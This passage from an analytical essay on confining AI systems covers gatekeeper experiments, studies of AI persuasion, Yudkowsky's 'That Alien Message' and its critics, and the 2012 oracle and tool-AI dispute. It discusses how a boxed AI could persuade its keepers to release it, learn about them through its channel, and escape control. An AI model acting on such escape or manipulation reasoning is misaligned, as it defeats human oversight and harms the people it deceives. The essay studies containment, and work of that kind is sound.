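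One reader offered to play as gatekeeper and bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make them release the AI. The reader predicted that nobody would accept. At those odds, the AI player would break even with a 1-in-11 (about 9%) chance of winning. This is below the bottom of the interval for Yudkowsky's five games, so the bet would have been attractive to anyone who could match his results against this opponent. However, a gatekeeper with $10,000 to lose is the kind that Shulman thought Yudkowsky could not beat.

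### Persuasion by language models

The spread of language models has allowed researchers to measure how far a machine can change people's minds by typing to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked for two to ten turns with a language model that tried to persuade them of a political position. They rated their agreement with statements on the issue before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. One month after the first study, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

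Some of the change therefore lasted, but more than half of it had faded. A laboratory could use this by requiring a long wait between the last conversation with an AI and any decision to release it. Yudkowsky's rules let the AI player skip such a delay.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use a custom-built chatbot for everyday purposes for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of these had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against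 their view.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that in a ballot on the policy, the quiet method would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points. One reason for the gap is that 40% of the people in the quiet group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its average effect on the rest was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, about a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

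Velez and colleagues concluded that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, whereas Yudkowsky's rules require the gatekeeper to have one. A laboratory could tell its staff to end any conversation that turned to the AI's release, leaving the AI with something closer to the quiet method. But the chatbot in the study had instructions to raise its subject at most once in a relevant conversation, and a superintelligence might accomplish much more with a few hints.

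These experiments support part of Yudkowsky's 2002 argument, since they show that a machine far short of superintelligence can change many people's opinions through text alone. They do not show that it could persuade someone to do what he has resolved not to do. The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and the participants lost nothing by changing their minds. The open conversation had, if anything, a smaller effect on people with stronger views, although this finding depended on the method of analysis. A committed gatekeeper would probably be harder to persuade than the average participant. But a boxed AI needs to persuade only the people who can release it, and the average effect is a poor guide to how much it could sway the most persuadable of them.

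## That Alien Message (2008): what a confined mind could work out

Yudkowsky's second argument against the box does not depend on the gatekeeper giving in. He thought that a mind much faster than its keepers, and much better at reasoning, would learn far more from a narrow channel than they expected. He argued the point about speed in a book chapter and the point about reasoning in a short story.

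### A year of thought in 31 seconds

Yudkowsky drafted the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, at the Institute in August 2006. It was published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic. Yudkowsky (2006) thought people underestimate intelligence because the word makes them think of Einstein, when they should think of humans as a species. The village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale that starts with the amoeba. People who miss this tend to imagine a superintelligence as "book-smarts-in-a-box", brilliant at chess or mathematics but no better than they are at handling people.

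He based his argument about speed on the physics of the brain. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that a computer the size of a brain could run a million times as fast as a brain, like the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment, and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, gives a lower figure of at least 10,000 times human speed. At 10,000 times, a year of thinking takes about 53 minutes.

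Yudkowsky expected readers to object that a fast mind can act no faster than the human hands working for it. He asked them to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. It would put all its creativity into finding the shortest route to faster tools. He claimed that an AI with access to the Internet could likewise cause large physical effects by sending messages, because people outside would carry out the first steps for it. He guessed that this might take a week, or about 19,500 years of thought at a million times human speed.

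Thinking faster would give an AI a lot of time to plan, but it would not speed up the people or experiments the plan depended on. After thinking for thousands of years about a step nobody has tried, the AI may still not know whether it works, and people outside have a week to notice something odd. Yudkowsky admitted that this was only the route he could think of, and supposed that a faster mind might find a better one.

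Yudkowsky was slightly more favorable to containment in the published chapter than he had been in 2001. He called an AI that does not want to hurt people the "indispensable protection", without which "no auxiliary defence can be regarded as safe". But he added that he was not saying it should be the only precaution, which leaves room for a box as a second precaution.

### The story

*That Alien Message*, which Yudkowsky posted on 22 May 2008, takes place in a world where the average person would score 140 on our IQ scale and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change. Someone has timed the changes so that their light reaches Earth at one-second intervals. Each time, one star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, so each change carries one bit.

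Almost all the planet's best minds work on the sequence. They soon see that it falls into groups of 32 bits. After about five hours, they notice that it nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, or 512 groups, which suggests a picture with 512 columns. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits, have arrived.

Years later, two theories remain. One is that the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they were made from, people sometimes show gifted students only the first 32 rows and ask them to predict the other 224.

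A second picture arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits are enough to show that it fits small movements in the five-dimensional space but none of the leading automaton theories. Physicists work out equations for the movement, then revise them heavily when the third picture arrives ten years later and shows how the movement changes. The fourth picture adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

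After thousands of years, people realise that creatures with tentacles are trying to teach them the word "rock". They infer that the creatures are not very bright and that our universe is probably a simulation on one of their computers. The creatures take a million years to explain how to reply. By then most people are in frozen sleep, and nine geniuses at a time run the planet. Humanity pretends to be stupid, learns how the creatures think, persuades them to allow access to their network, and gains the means to act in their world. All this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the creatures.

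The humans stand for the AI in the box, and the creatures stand for its makers. Half a billion years pass for the humans in three days for their keepers, so the humans think about 60 billion times as fast, far more than the million times in the chapter. At a million times human speed, an AI would have about nine hours to think in the thirtieth of a second between two frames of ordinary video. The story's physicists have ten years for each picture, which at that speed would take more than five minutes. An AI could store the frames and study them later, but its keepers would have that extra time too.

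The story conveys well what it would be like to be the faster side. It is weaker as evidence, because Yudkowsky chose to make one of the elegant theories true and to have the creatures hand over network access within half an hour. Even so, the first picture is not enough to establish which theory is true, and the automaton theory survives for ten years until a new observation contradicts it.

A reader called Caledonian objected that the humans had grown up in a rich world and already learned mathematics, physics and biology from it, whereas a mind that had only ever received the flickering would have had nothing to reason with. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this by arguing that mathematicians could invent calculus and the geometry of projections without ever seeing a moving ball or a picture. That is plausible for mathematics, but less so for the evolutionary psychology that the humans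 use to understand the creatures, which they could only have learned from living things on Earth.

### How many bits are in three frames

Yudkowsky concluded from the story that a superintelligence that reasoned by Bayes's theorem and watched a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter bends space and time. Yudkowsky allowed that the AI might still favor Newton's older theory, but he thought it would be directly considering Einstein's. He added that it might guess Einstein's theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

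A lack of raw data is not the obstacle. A modest webcam frame has 640 × 480 = 307,200 pixels, and each pixel has 24 bits, 8 each for red, green and blue. That makes about 7.4 million bits per frame and 22 million for three frames, compared with 12.6 million for the first three pictures in the story.

The laws of physics can be written in far fewer bits than three frames. The best-known criticism of the claim is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, published in April 2023 by a computational physicist who writes on forums as titotal. One reader replied that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. Another recalled that Yudkowsky had put the laws of physics at about 500 bits. Three frames contain about 2,800 times as many bits as the larger estimate.

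The comparison matters because Yudkowsky's ideal was Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It initially gives a program of *L* bits a weight of about 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight, and then updates on what it observes. One bit of observation can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. A law 500 bits long therefore needs about 500 bits of relevant evidence to become a serious candidate, and three frames contain tens of thousands of times that many bits.

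But most of those bits are irrelevant. Yudkowsky himself noted that a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit provides no information about anything it isn't correlated with. Three frames of a falling apple have nearly the same background, and some of the differences between them are random camera noise.

Only a tiny part of the data directly concerns gravity. Three frames give three positions of the apple, from which an AI could calculate two speeds and one acceleration. If the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, the apple falls 9.8 × (1/30)², or about 0.011 metres, farther in the second interval than in the first. In a picture that covers one metre from top to bottom, this is about five pixels. An AI that could locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel would know its acceleration to within about 5%, which amounts to only four or five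 bits of information. It would need a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration was constant.

A theory also has to explain how the laws of physics lead to these particular pixels, so it needs a planet, an apple, a light source and a camera. Readers of titotal's critique called these extra assumptions "bridge rules". One thought the bridge rules would be far longer than the laws, and that an ideal reasoner might prefer more complicated laws if they made the bridge rules simpler. Another guessed that a megabyte of bridge rules would be enough.

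That guess can be tested against the size of the frames. An ideal reasoner accepts a megabyte of bridge rules only if they shorten its description of the pictures by more than a megabyte. The three frames take up 2.8 megabytes uncompressed. Suppose an ordinary compression program, which contains no physics, reduces them to a quarter of that, or 0.7 megabytes. The bridge rules would then take up more space than they could save. These figures are rough, but they suggest that Yudkowsky's claim fails for three frames and could well hold for a longer recording, such as an hour of varied video, which has 108,000 frames.

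### Enough information but not enough computation

Yudkowsky described a way to get the bridge rules with little added specification. With infinite computing power, a reasoner could simulate every possible universe that has simple physics and look for those in which the observed message occurs. Apples and cameras would arise on their own in the simulations, so the reasoner would have to specify only where to look.

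No physical machine could do this. There are 2<sup>500</sup> programs of 500 bits, or about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup>, while the observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A machine that runs a million times faster can search programs only about 20 bits longer in the same time. Any real mind therefore has to use shortcuts to find good theories, as human physicists do, and nobody knows how good a superintelligence's shortcuts would be.

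Some of titotal's readers argued about this at length. One pointed out that an ordinary computer cannot faithfully simulate most quantum systems in a reasonable time, so a limited mind would probably settle on an approximation first. Another answered that, without simulating anything, the mind could notice that simple symmetries kept turning up in its own rough models and look for laws with the same symmetries. A third asked titotal whether the critique was about AIXI, a theoretical agent that reasons by Solomonoff induction, or about a superintelligence that someone could build. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these two kinds of agent.

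Yudkowsky was more careful about this than his sentence on the apple suggests. He wrote in *That Alien Message* that he would like to say no mind, not even a superintelligence, will ever come close to using its senses efficiently. He did not trust himself to set such limits, though he would have bet on this one at moderate odds.

A reader named Pearson proposed building a simplified version of the ideal reasoner and showing it three frames to see what it would infer. Someone in the same discussion warned that anyone with an AI good enough for this experiment had either already solved Friendliness or doomed humanity. That may be true of a superintelligence, but it is no reason to avoid testing weaker programs. Such tests could at least show how much physics can be inferred from a given amount of video.

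### Newton, Einstein and the accelerating spaceship

The critique by titotal is mostly about a different problem, which is that many incompatible laws predict the same three frames. But titotal grants that an AI could learn a lot very quickly from its first few images. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre would shift more than those near its edge, which would suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. Each new frame would soon add less, though, and frame 2,001 would add hardly anything to the first 2,000.

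In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, but a webcam cannot detect this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (The critique's figure is more than ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but the conclusion is the same.) A light breeze exerts billions of times more force on an apple. Two apples falling side by side without visibly approaching each other would even look like evidence against Newton's theory.

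An AI that knew nothing about the Earth could explain the apple's fall in simpler ways. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might naturally accelerate downwards. The camera might be aboard a spaceship whose engines were running. To arrive at Newton's explanation, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen object some 10<sup>25</sup> times as massive as anything in the picture lay below it. The AI could not check how gravity weakens with distance, because a fall of one metre near the Earth's surface changes the apple's acceleration by about three parts in ten million.

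The spaceship, however, partly supports Yudkowsky. Einstein built general relativity on the idea that a person in a closed room cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration. An AI that listed both explanations and noticed that the frames could not distinguish them would have found Einstein's starting point. It would have no evidence for general relativity, but Yudkowsky had claimed only that it would consider the theory. The critique attributes to him the stronger claim that the AI would give the theory a fairly high probability.

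How seriously the AI would take general relativity depends on how much longer the theory is than Newton's. Their predictions for the apple's fall differ by only about one part in a billion, so the frames fit both theories equally well and don't change the odds between them. If general relativity takes *d* more bits to state, its odds relative to Newton's theory stay at 1 to 2<sup>*d*</sup>. Ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely, which is still likely enough to consider. A hundred extra bits would make it about 10<sup>30</sup> times less likely.

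The longest exchange under the critique was about the size of *d*. One reader argued that Newton's theory only seems simpler because people learn it first, and that Einstein's main equation fits on one line for anyone who knows curved geometry. He also thought titotal was confusing a law that is simple to state with one that is easy to compute, since physicists admire some equations that nobody can solve in general. titotal conceded that general relativity might be the simpler theory for someone who already knew what Einstein knew about light and electricity, but pointed out that an AI with three frames would know none of this. The reader did not defend the claim about three frames, and remarked that Yudkowsky sometimes says more than his larger point needs.

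Astronomers could choose between Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity because they had the right observations. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers needed precise records over a long period to establish this, and footage from a webcam pointed at an apple could not replace those records.

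The critique ends by revealing that both pictures titotal had asked readers to study, one of an apple and one of grass, were computer graphics. Neither program that produced them contained Newton's or Einstein's laws, so an AI that inferred real physics from the pictures would have been wrong about the world it was looking at. One reader objected that the graphics would still hold clues to the outside world, since the people who made them had seen real apples. That is reasonable, but the keepers of a boxed AI could show it artificial scenes designed to reveal as little as possible.

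### Programs that look for laws

Several research groups have since used programs to look for physical laws in video, usually with a good deal of help. *Physics-Grounded Motion Forecasting via Equation Discovery for Trajectory-Guided Image-to-Video Generation* (2025) reports a method for finding equations of motion from one or a few clips, without extensive training. The videos showed controlled laboratory scenes, and a ready-made program tracked the moving objects, so the method did not have to discover that there were objects. In *Pixel2Phys*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from raw video and recover compact equations by repeatedly proposing, testing and refining them. They note that most pixels carry little or no physical meaning.

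*Physics from Video* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves when a video is enough to determine a simple law of motion. The law is *z*″ + *γ*<sub>1</sub>*z*′ + *γ*<sub>0</sub>*z* = 0, which describes, for example, a swinging weight that gradually comes to rest. The program is given the form of the equation and has to find the two constants. If the weight swings back and forth, one clip is enough, provided the weight passes through the same positions at least three times at different speeds. If it slowly returns to rest without swinging, the program needs three different clips, and a longer recording of the same movement cannot replace them. A single falling apple passes each height only once, so it would not meet the condition for one clip.

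People give all these programs either the general form of the answer or a set of equations to search. Inventing a new kind of theory is harder. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too little data to have generalised from it, and that language models cannot make the leap he made. The first claim supports Yudkowsky, since it means that a mind can reach general relativity without much data. But Einstein also had two centuries of physics to work from.

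Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed testing this leap by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity. The Chinese science newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes several similar attempts. An independent researcher trained a model on texts from before 1900 and told it about experiments that had puzzled physicists. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. In another experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law, and the model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each.

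We can infer little from these results about what a much stronger AI could do. Researchers cannot give the leading models this test, because those models were trained on text about relativity. The leading models have also made other kinds of discoveries. 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance.

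One of the attempts is directly relevant to boxing because its makers restricted what a model could learn and still misjudged what their data contained. They tried to build a model that knew nothing about events after 1930, but some of its historical texts had the wrong dates or contained later material, so it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

### What the weaker claim means for a box

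A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim is therefore quite credible. A capable AI will probably learn things from its channel that its keepers did not intend to tell it. However, it will not learn everything, and it will not work out the laws of the universe from three frames of an apple.

How much this matters depends on what the AI learns. In a comment on *That Alien Message*, a reader named Marcello listed what an AI might infer from a video of a falling rock, including the strength of the planet's gravity, the density of its air, the structure of the camera and the fact that the camera's makers see in three colours. Another reader, Nick, answered that creatures with many different psychologies could live on such a planet, so the AI would still have little idea how to manipulate them. Keepers therefore have more to fear from what an AI learns about them than from what it learns about physics,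 and it can learn about them directly by talking to them. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a hundred-word reply contains about 500 bits, many of which concern the person who typed it.

Keepers could ration this information, and titotal's argument gives them some reason to. If an AI needs particular observations to decide between its theories, it has to wait for them or ask. Its questions are a kind of experiment, and the keepers can read them and refuse to answer. But rationing comes too late for a language model, which is trained on text about gravity and people before it is confined.

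The humans in the story, however, understand their keepers' universe for ages without being able to affect it. They become dangerous only after the creatures teach them to reply and give them access to a network. A box that limits output can therefore still protect people from an AI that knows much more than they think, as long as the limit does not depend on what the AI knows. Having staff watch for suspicious answers does depend on this, since the AI may have worked out what they find suspicious. A limit on the number of answers works regardless of the AI's knowledge. If it may give only twenty yes-or-no answers, it can choose among 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, replies, and its keepers can decide beforehand what they will do after each one.

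## Machines that only answer questions: the dispute of 2008 to 2012

Some people hoped to make confining an AI in a box unnecessary by building an oracle, an AI that would only answer questions and leave every action to the people who asked. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* contrasts this with a "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes. Yudkowsky thought that building a safe oracle would take much of the same work as building a Friendly AI. In 2012 this became part of a dispute over whether the Institute deserved its donors' money.

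### Why an oracle would need goals

People who reinvent the oracle usually say that a machine that only answers questions would need no goals, and so would not have to be Friendly. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that it would need goals to decide how to think. To answer a hard question, it has to choose what information to gather, which methods to try and which of countless possible outputs to print. If it becomes superintelligent by rewriting its own code, it also has to choose among possible changes. Nearly all random choices would produce nonsense, so something in the machine has to steer it towards the few that work.

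He thought people overlook this because answering a question doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. A man who is asked the time and says "7:30" does not notice wanting anything. Yet his answer depends on a watch he bought with money he had earned, and on turning his head, a skill he learned as an infant.

Yudkowsky measured this steering by how small a target a process can hit among all the possibilities. Suppose an answer is 1,000 bits long and 2<sup>100</sup> of the 2<sup>1000</sup> possible strings are correct. A random string is correct with probability 2<sup>−900</sup>, so a machine that reliably prints a correct one has done 900 bits of selection.

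The argument shows that an oracle must direct its own computation, but not that it will try to change the world. A chess program picks a good move out of billions of possible continuations without trying to secure its electricity supply. For an oracle to try to change the world, it would also have to recognise that more hardware or information would improve its answers, and be free to choose plans for getting them. Yudkowsky expected both to be true of a superintelligence. In one of his examples, an oracle fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions that it can answer quickly and with little computation. This could happen if its makers rewarded it for the number of questions it answered, but it is much less likely if the oracle works on one question with fixed resources and then stops.

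He also asked whether an oracle would care about the consequences of its answers. Its users would wield powers that no human could have invented, and he compared them to politicians who can launch nuclear weapons they could not have built. The oracle could protect them by warning them whenever a plan threatened something they valued. But to do that reliably, it would have to understand and share their values, and building a machine that does so is the problem of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky wondered why such a machine would still need people to ask it questions.

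Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require a machine with general human intelligence. By analogy, Yudkowsky called an oracle "FAI-complete" if a user could ask it for the code of an AI that always does the right thing and get a correct answer. Building that oracle would therefore be at least as hard as building a Friendly AI. This argument is convincing for a machine that can answer any question in English, but a machine that only predicts the shapes of proteins could be very useful without any ability to tell right from wrong.

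### An AI that must have no effects

*Dreams of Friendliness* also includes an imaginary conversation in which someone proposes sealing the AI in a box so that it can affect the world only by talking. Yudkowsky responds by citing his experiments and asking when anyone last downloaded a security patch for their brain. The other speaker then suggests relying on the AI's goals instead of confinement, by having it assign infinite negative value to affecting the world in any way except through its answers.

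Yudkowsky replied that thinking is a physical process. A spinning hard drive's gravity shifts objects outside the room by perhaps the width of a neutron, and such disturbances can grow into large ones, as they do in the weather. One reader recalled that programmers used to make the much bigger drives of earlier decades creep across the floor.

The infinite penalty therefore fails mathematically. If an action has value *u* when it causes no forbidden effect, and a probability *p* of causing one, its expected value is (1 − *p*)*u* − *p* × ∞. This is minus infinity for every *p* above zero. All the AI's options, including doing nothing, are then equally bad, so the goal gives it no reason to choose among them.

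A finite penalty would avoid this, because the AI could still prefer a small disturbance to a large one. Yudkowsky admitted that he had picked a silly version of the idea, though one he had heard people propose. The programmers would still have to define which effects count. People divide the world into objects and noteworthy events, and he warned that a superintelligence might divide it differently. "The way the programmers meant it" is not a physical category. He said that specifying an oracle that behaved as people imagined would be a large problem in Friendly AI, but he did not say that building one was impossible.

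A reader asked whether making the first Friendly AI an oracle would be a worthwhile extra precaution, or would add only two "bits" of safety to the fifty that the theory already provided. If each bit halves the chance of disaster, fifty bits reduce it to about one in 10<sup>15</sup>, and two more make little practical difference. If the theory provides only three bits, two more reduce the chance from 1 in 8 to 1 in 32, which would be well worth having. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that he reconsidered the idea every year or so, and asked how much safety it would add, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought oracles might be important. He preferred the name "Friendly Oracle AI", because its makers would still need all of the theory.

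### Chalmers on a sealed world

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, examined how completely anyone could seal an AI in. A blogger's report, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), lists the rules he gave in a talk that October. Researchers would create the AI inside a simulated world, give it no way out and no outside input, and go slowly. They could watch the AI, but it must not be able to learn how they reacted.

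In a paper the following year, Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI that has no effect on people is of no use or interest to them. To get anything from it, they must at least observe it, which lets some information out of the simulation and affects them. They can also decide to release it. An AI that can talk to them could describe the diseases it would cure if they let it out. Even without talking, an AI that knows enough about human psychology could behave in a way that makes its observers want to release it.

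Chalmers therefore thought it was as important to keep information from getting in as to keep the AI from getting out. But some information would always get in, because the design of the simulated world would contain clues about its designers. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

Chalmers was right that a useful AI cannot be perfectly sealed, but this does not make every leak equally dangerous, and he did not claim that it did. He recommended simulated worlds for the early stages, when the AI would be less capable, and thought them almost certainly safer than giving an AI a physical body. If the AI's thinking ran on a process outside the simulated physics, it would not find its own brain in its world and would have trouble improving it. Chalmers expected such an AI to conclude that mind and body are separate. If its keepers disliked what they saw,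 they could slow the simulation down. He thought that switching it off might amount to genocide if the AIs inside were conscious. Slowing it would also remove the AI's speed advantage, on which Vinge's and Yudkowsky's thought experiments depend.

Chalmers said little about oracles. He thought an AI that answered questions and had no goals of its own might pose fewer risks in responsible hands and could be a useful first step. But he expected the arrangement to be unstable because somebody would eventually build AIs with goals.

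### Karnofsky and the map program

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, the American charity evaluator he had co-founded. In an earlier GiveWell blog post, he had called it a shame that many people laughed off the enormous risks of AI, but he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell (2011) then published his long conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the Institute. Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly, much like the emergency code in Yudkowsky's improvements counter. When Tallinn conceded that it was hard to judge the value of such tools so far in advance, Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

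In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published on 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) advised people not to fund the Institute. He thought that, given its finances at the time, withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating. He suggested that people who cared about the cause could put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation. This was a serious matter for a charity with a 2009 budget of about $541,000 that had lost about $119,000, or 22% of that budget, to theft. Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, had seen a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not clearly answered in writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group.

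Karnofsky's first objection was that the Institute's own plan was extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched on an AI that it had designed and believed to be Friendly, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. In his experience, complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one would depend entirely on an untested theory.

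He thought the Institute had ignored a safer possibility he called tool AI, software that computes and displays options but does not act on them. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get anyone to go anywhere.

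Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as a choice between two instructions. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can have the program display the action instead of carrying it out. He wrote that most or all modern software allowed this. Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

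Karnofsky insisted that a tool was not an AI in a box. He thought the Institute's discussions of oracles assumed either a hostile AI held by force or one with a carefully designed goal of being helpful. A tool would have no goals, he argued, so it would need neither containment nor a theory of Friendliness. Some readers objected that he had misunderstood the word "oracle", which to them had always meant an AI with the goal of answering questions, whether or not it was in a box.

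He also answered three objections he had heard in conversation. If a tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why, and leave that to people. If people used it to improve its own software, they could set the process to stop after a fixed number of rounds and produce a better tool. And if someone built an agent anyway to gain power quickly, that person would already be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to apply the Institute's theory. He thought the remedy was security against reckless people. He also expected a tool to help researchers work out how to build a safe agent, perhaps so well that it would make all earlier work on Friendliness irrelevant.

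### Yudkowsky's reply

On 12 June, Yudkowsky (2012) published his answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, with contributions from Muehlhauser and Shulman. He called Karnofsky's proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" and made four main points.

Yudkowsky argued first that the Institute's work would be useful even if Karnofsky was right. He said a planning oracle and an agent would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behaviour, since both would need a model of the world and would have to identify the user within it. He compared the idea that Friendly AI researchers could work only on agents to the idea that an analyst who had improved sales of oranges could not do the same for bananas. This is a reasonable defence of the staff's skills, but it doesn't show that tools are dangerous. Karnofsky answered that if tools were the best approach, safety would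 depend mostly on careful software developers, and the value of a separate team of specialists was unclear.

Yudkowsky's second point was that tools have hidden dangers of their own. He began with map programs, which cannot check every route and so must choose which ones to explore. A standard method called A* search ranks each partial route by its length so far plus an estimate of the distance left. If the estimate is never too high, the method finds the shortest route. To save time, a programmer can multiply the estimate by a weight, say 1.5, and accept a route up to 1.5 times as long as the best one. The route shown then depends on the details of the search as well as on what the driver wanted.

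For harder problems, the search itself has to be inventive. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new code. To do better than humanity on such problems, an oracle must also be able to do original research and write programs. Yudkowsky concluded that such an oracle could not be a simple prediction procedure with a display attached.

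Deciding what an oracle should display is also difficult. If a chess computer explains a move completely, it produces a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to check the prediction. Its makers might then reward it for plans that users understand, or for giving users accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that death is certain and near, so it gives that answer. The disease is then gone at no cost, and the patient's last belief was accurate.

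That example works only if the program chooses its words according to how the user will react. Karnofsky had specified a display that only reports the result of the calculation. Yudkowsky's point about unverifiable answers is harder to rebut. A driver can check a route on a map, but someone who follows a superhuman tool's plan without being able to check it relies on the tool almost as fully as if it had acted by itself, and in that respect is back in the position of a gatekeeper.

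Yudkowsky wrote almost nothing about boxing itself in the reply. He did not mention the AI-box experiments, and he referred to a "spirit-in-a-box" only to mock the habit of imagining a program as a little person. His closest remark was that he had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human has to approve an AI's suggestions, but had not made much progress in stating it precisely. This was a significant gap because his case against both boxes and tools depended on the claim that such approval was worth little.

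Yudkowsky's third point was that nobody should blame the Institute for not discussing tool AI, which was only one of many supposedly obvious solutions. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, wanted to merge people with machines. The leading AI textbook spent three and a half pages on the risks without mentioning tools, and Yudkowsky listed Good, Vinge and Asimov among those who had not thought of the idea. Good is an awkward choice, because he had proposed a single "futuristic oracle" in 1962. Yudkowsky had also written in 2008 that people kept reinventing the oracle, and he was now describing tool AI as a kind of oracle. Karnofsky replied that the Institute should be expected to anticipate the stronger criticisms. Muehlhauser had already conceded that the Institute had not published a clear answer.

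Yudkowsky had a stronger reply to Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of tools. He pointed out that computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without a person's approval, and that trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. People notice software that prompts them for a decision, but most software runs without such prompts because human input would be too slow or add too little.

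Yudkowsky's fourth point was that the world needs full-time specialists to judge such proposals. He thought that the choice between an oracle and an agent should fall to someone who could work out what each design would do. He wrote that "Just make suggestions" was "just more English" until someone turned it into mathematics. He also rejected the 90% estimate. He had never thought that a proof guaranteed safety, only that failure was certain without one, and he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that careful people would miss something. The question is fair, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky's certainty that failure would follow without a proof.

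### The burning house

The dispute was most precise in the comments, where Karnofsky proposed a test case based on AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every possible program. His version would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but it would contain no code for carrying the policy out. People would study the policy, adjust the program until the results looked safe, and then act on them by other means. They would automate more of the process only after it had worked many times.

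Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not do this even in theory. It predicts and pursues patterns in its own input, such as a reward signal, and its makers cannot tell which of its internal programs refer to atoms, people or anything else, so they could not instruct it to bring about a state of the outside world. He said nobody yet knew how to specify even a very simple case, a program that tries to create a certain moving pattern in a toy universe and keeps that aim whatever theory of the universe it adopts.

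Printing the effects of a plan was a separate problem. Suppose there are two plans for rescuing someone's grandmother from a burning house, and one destroys her music collection. A program with no information that people value music may leave this out. If it lists every effect, down to each change in its own files, the list will be too long for anyone to finish. The program needs information about what its users care about to choose which effects to report.

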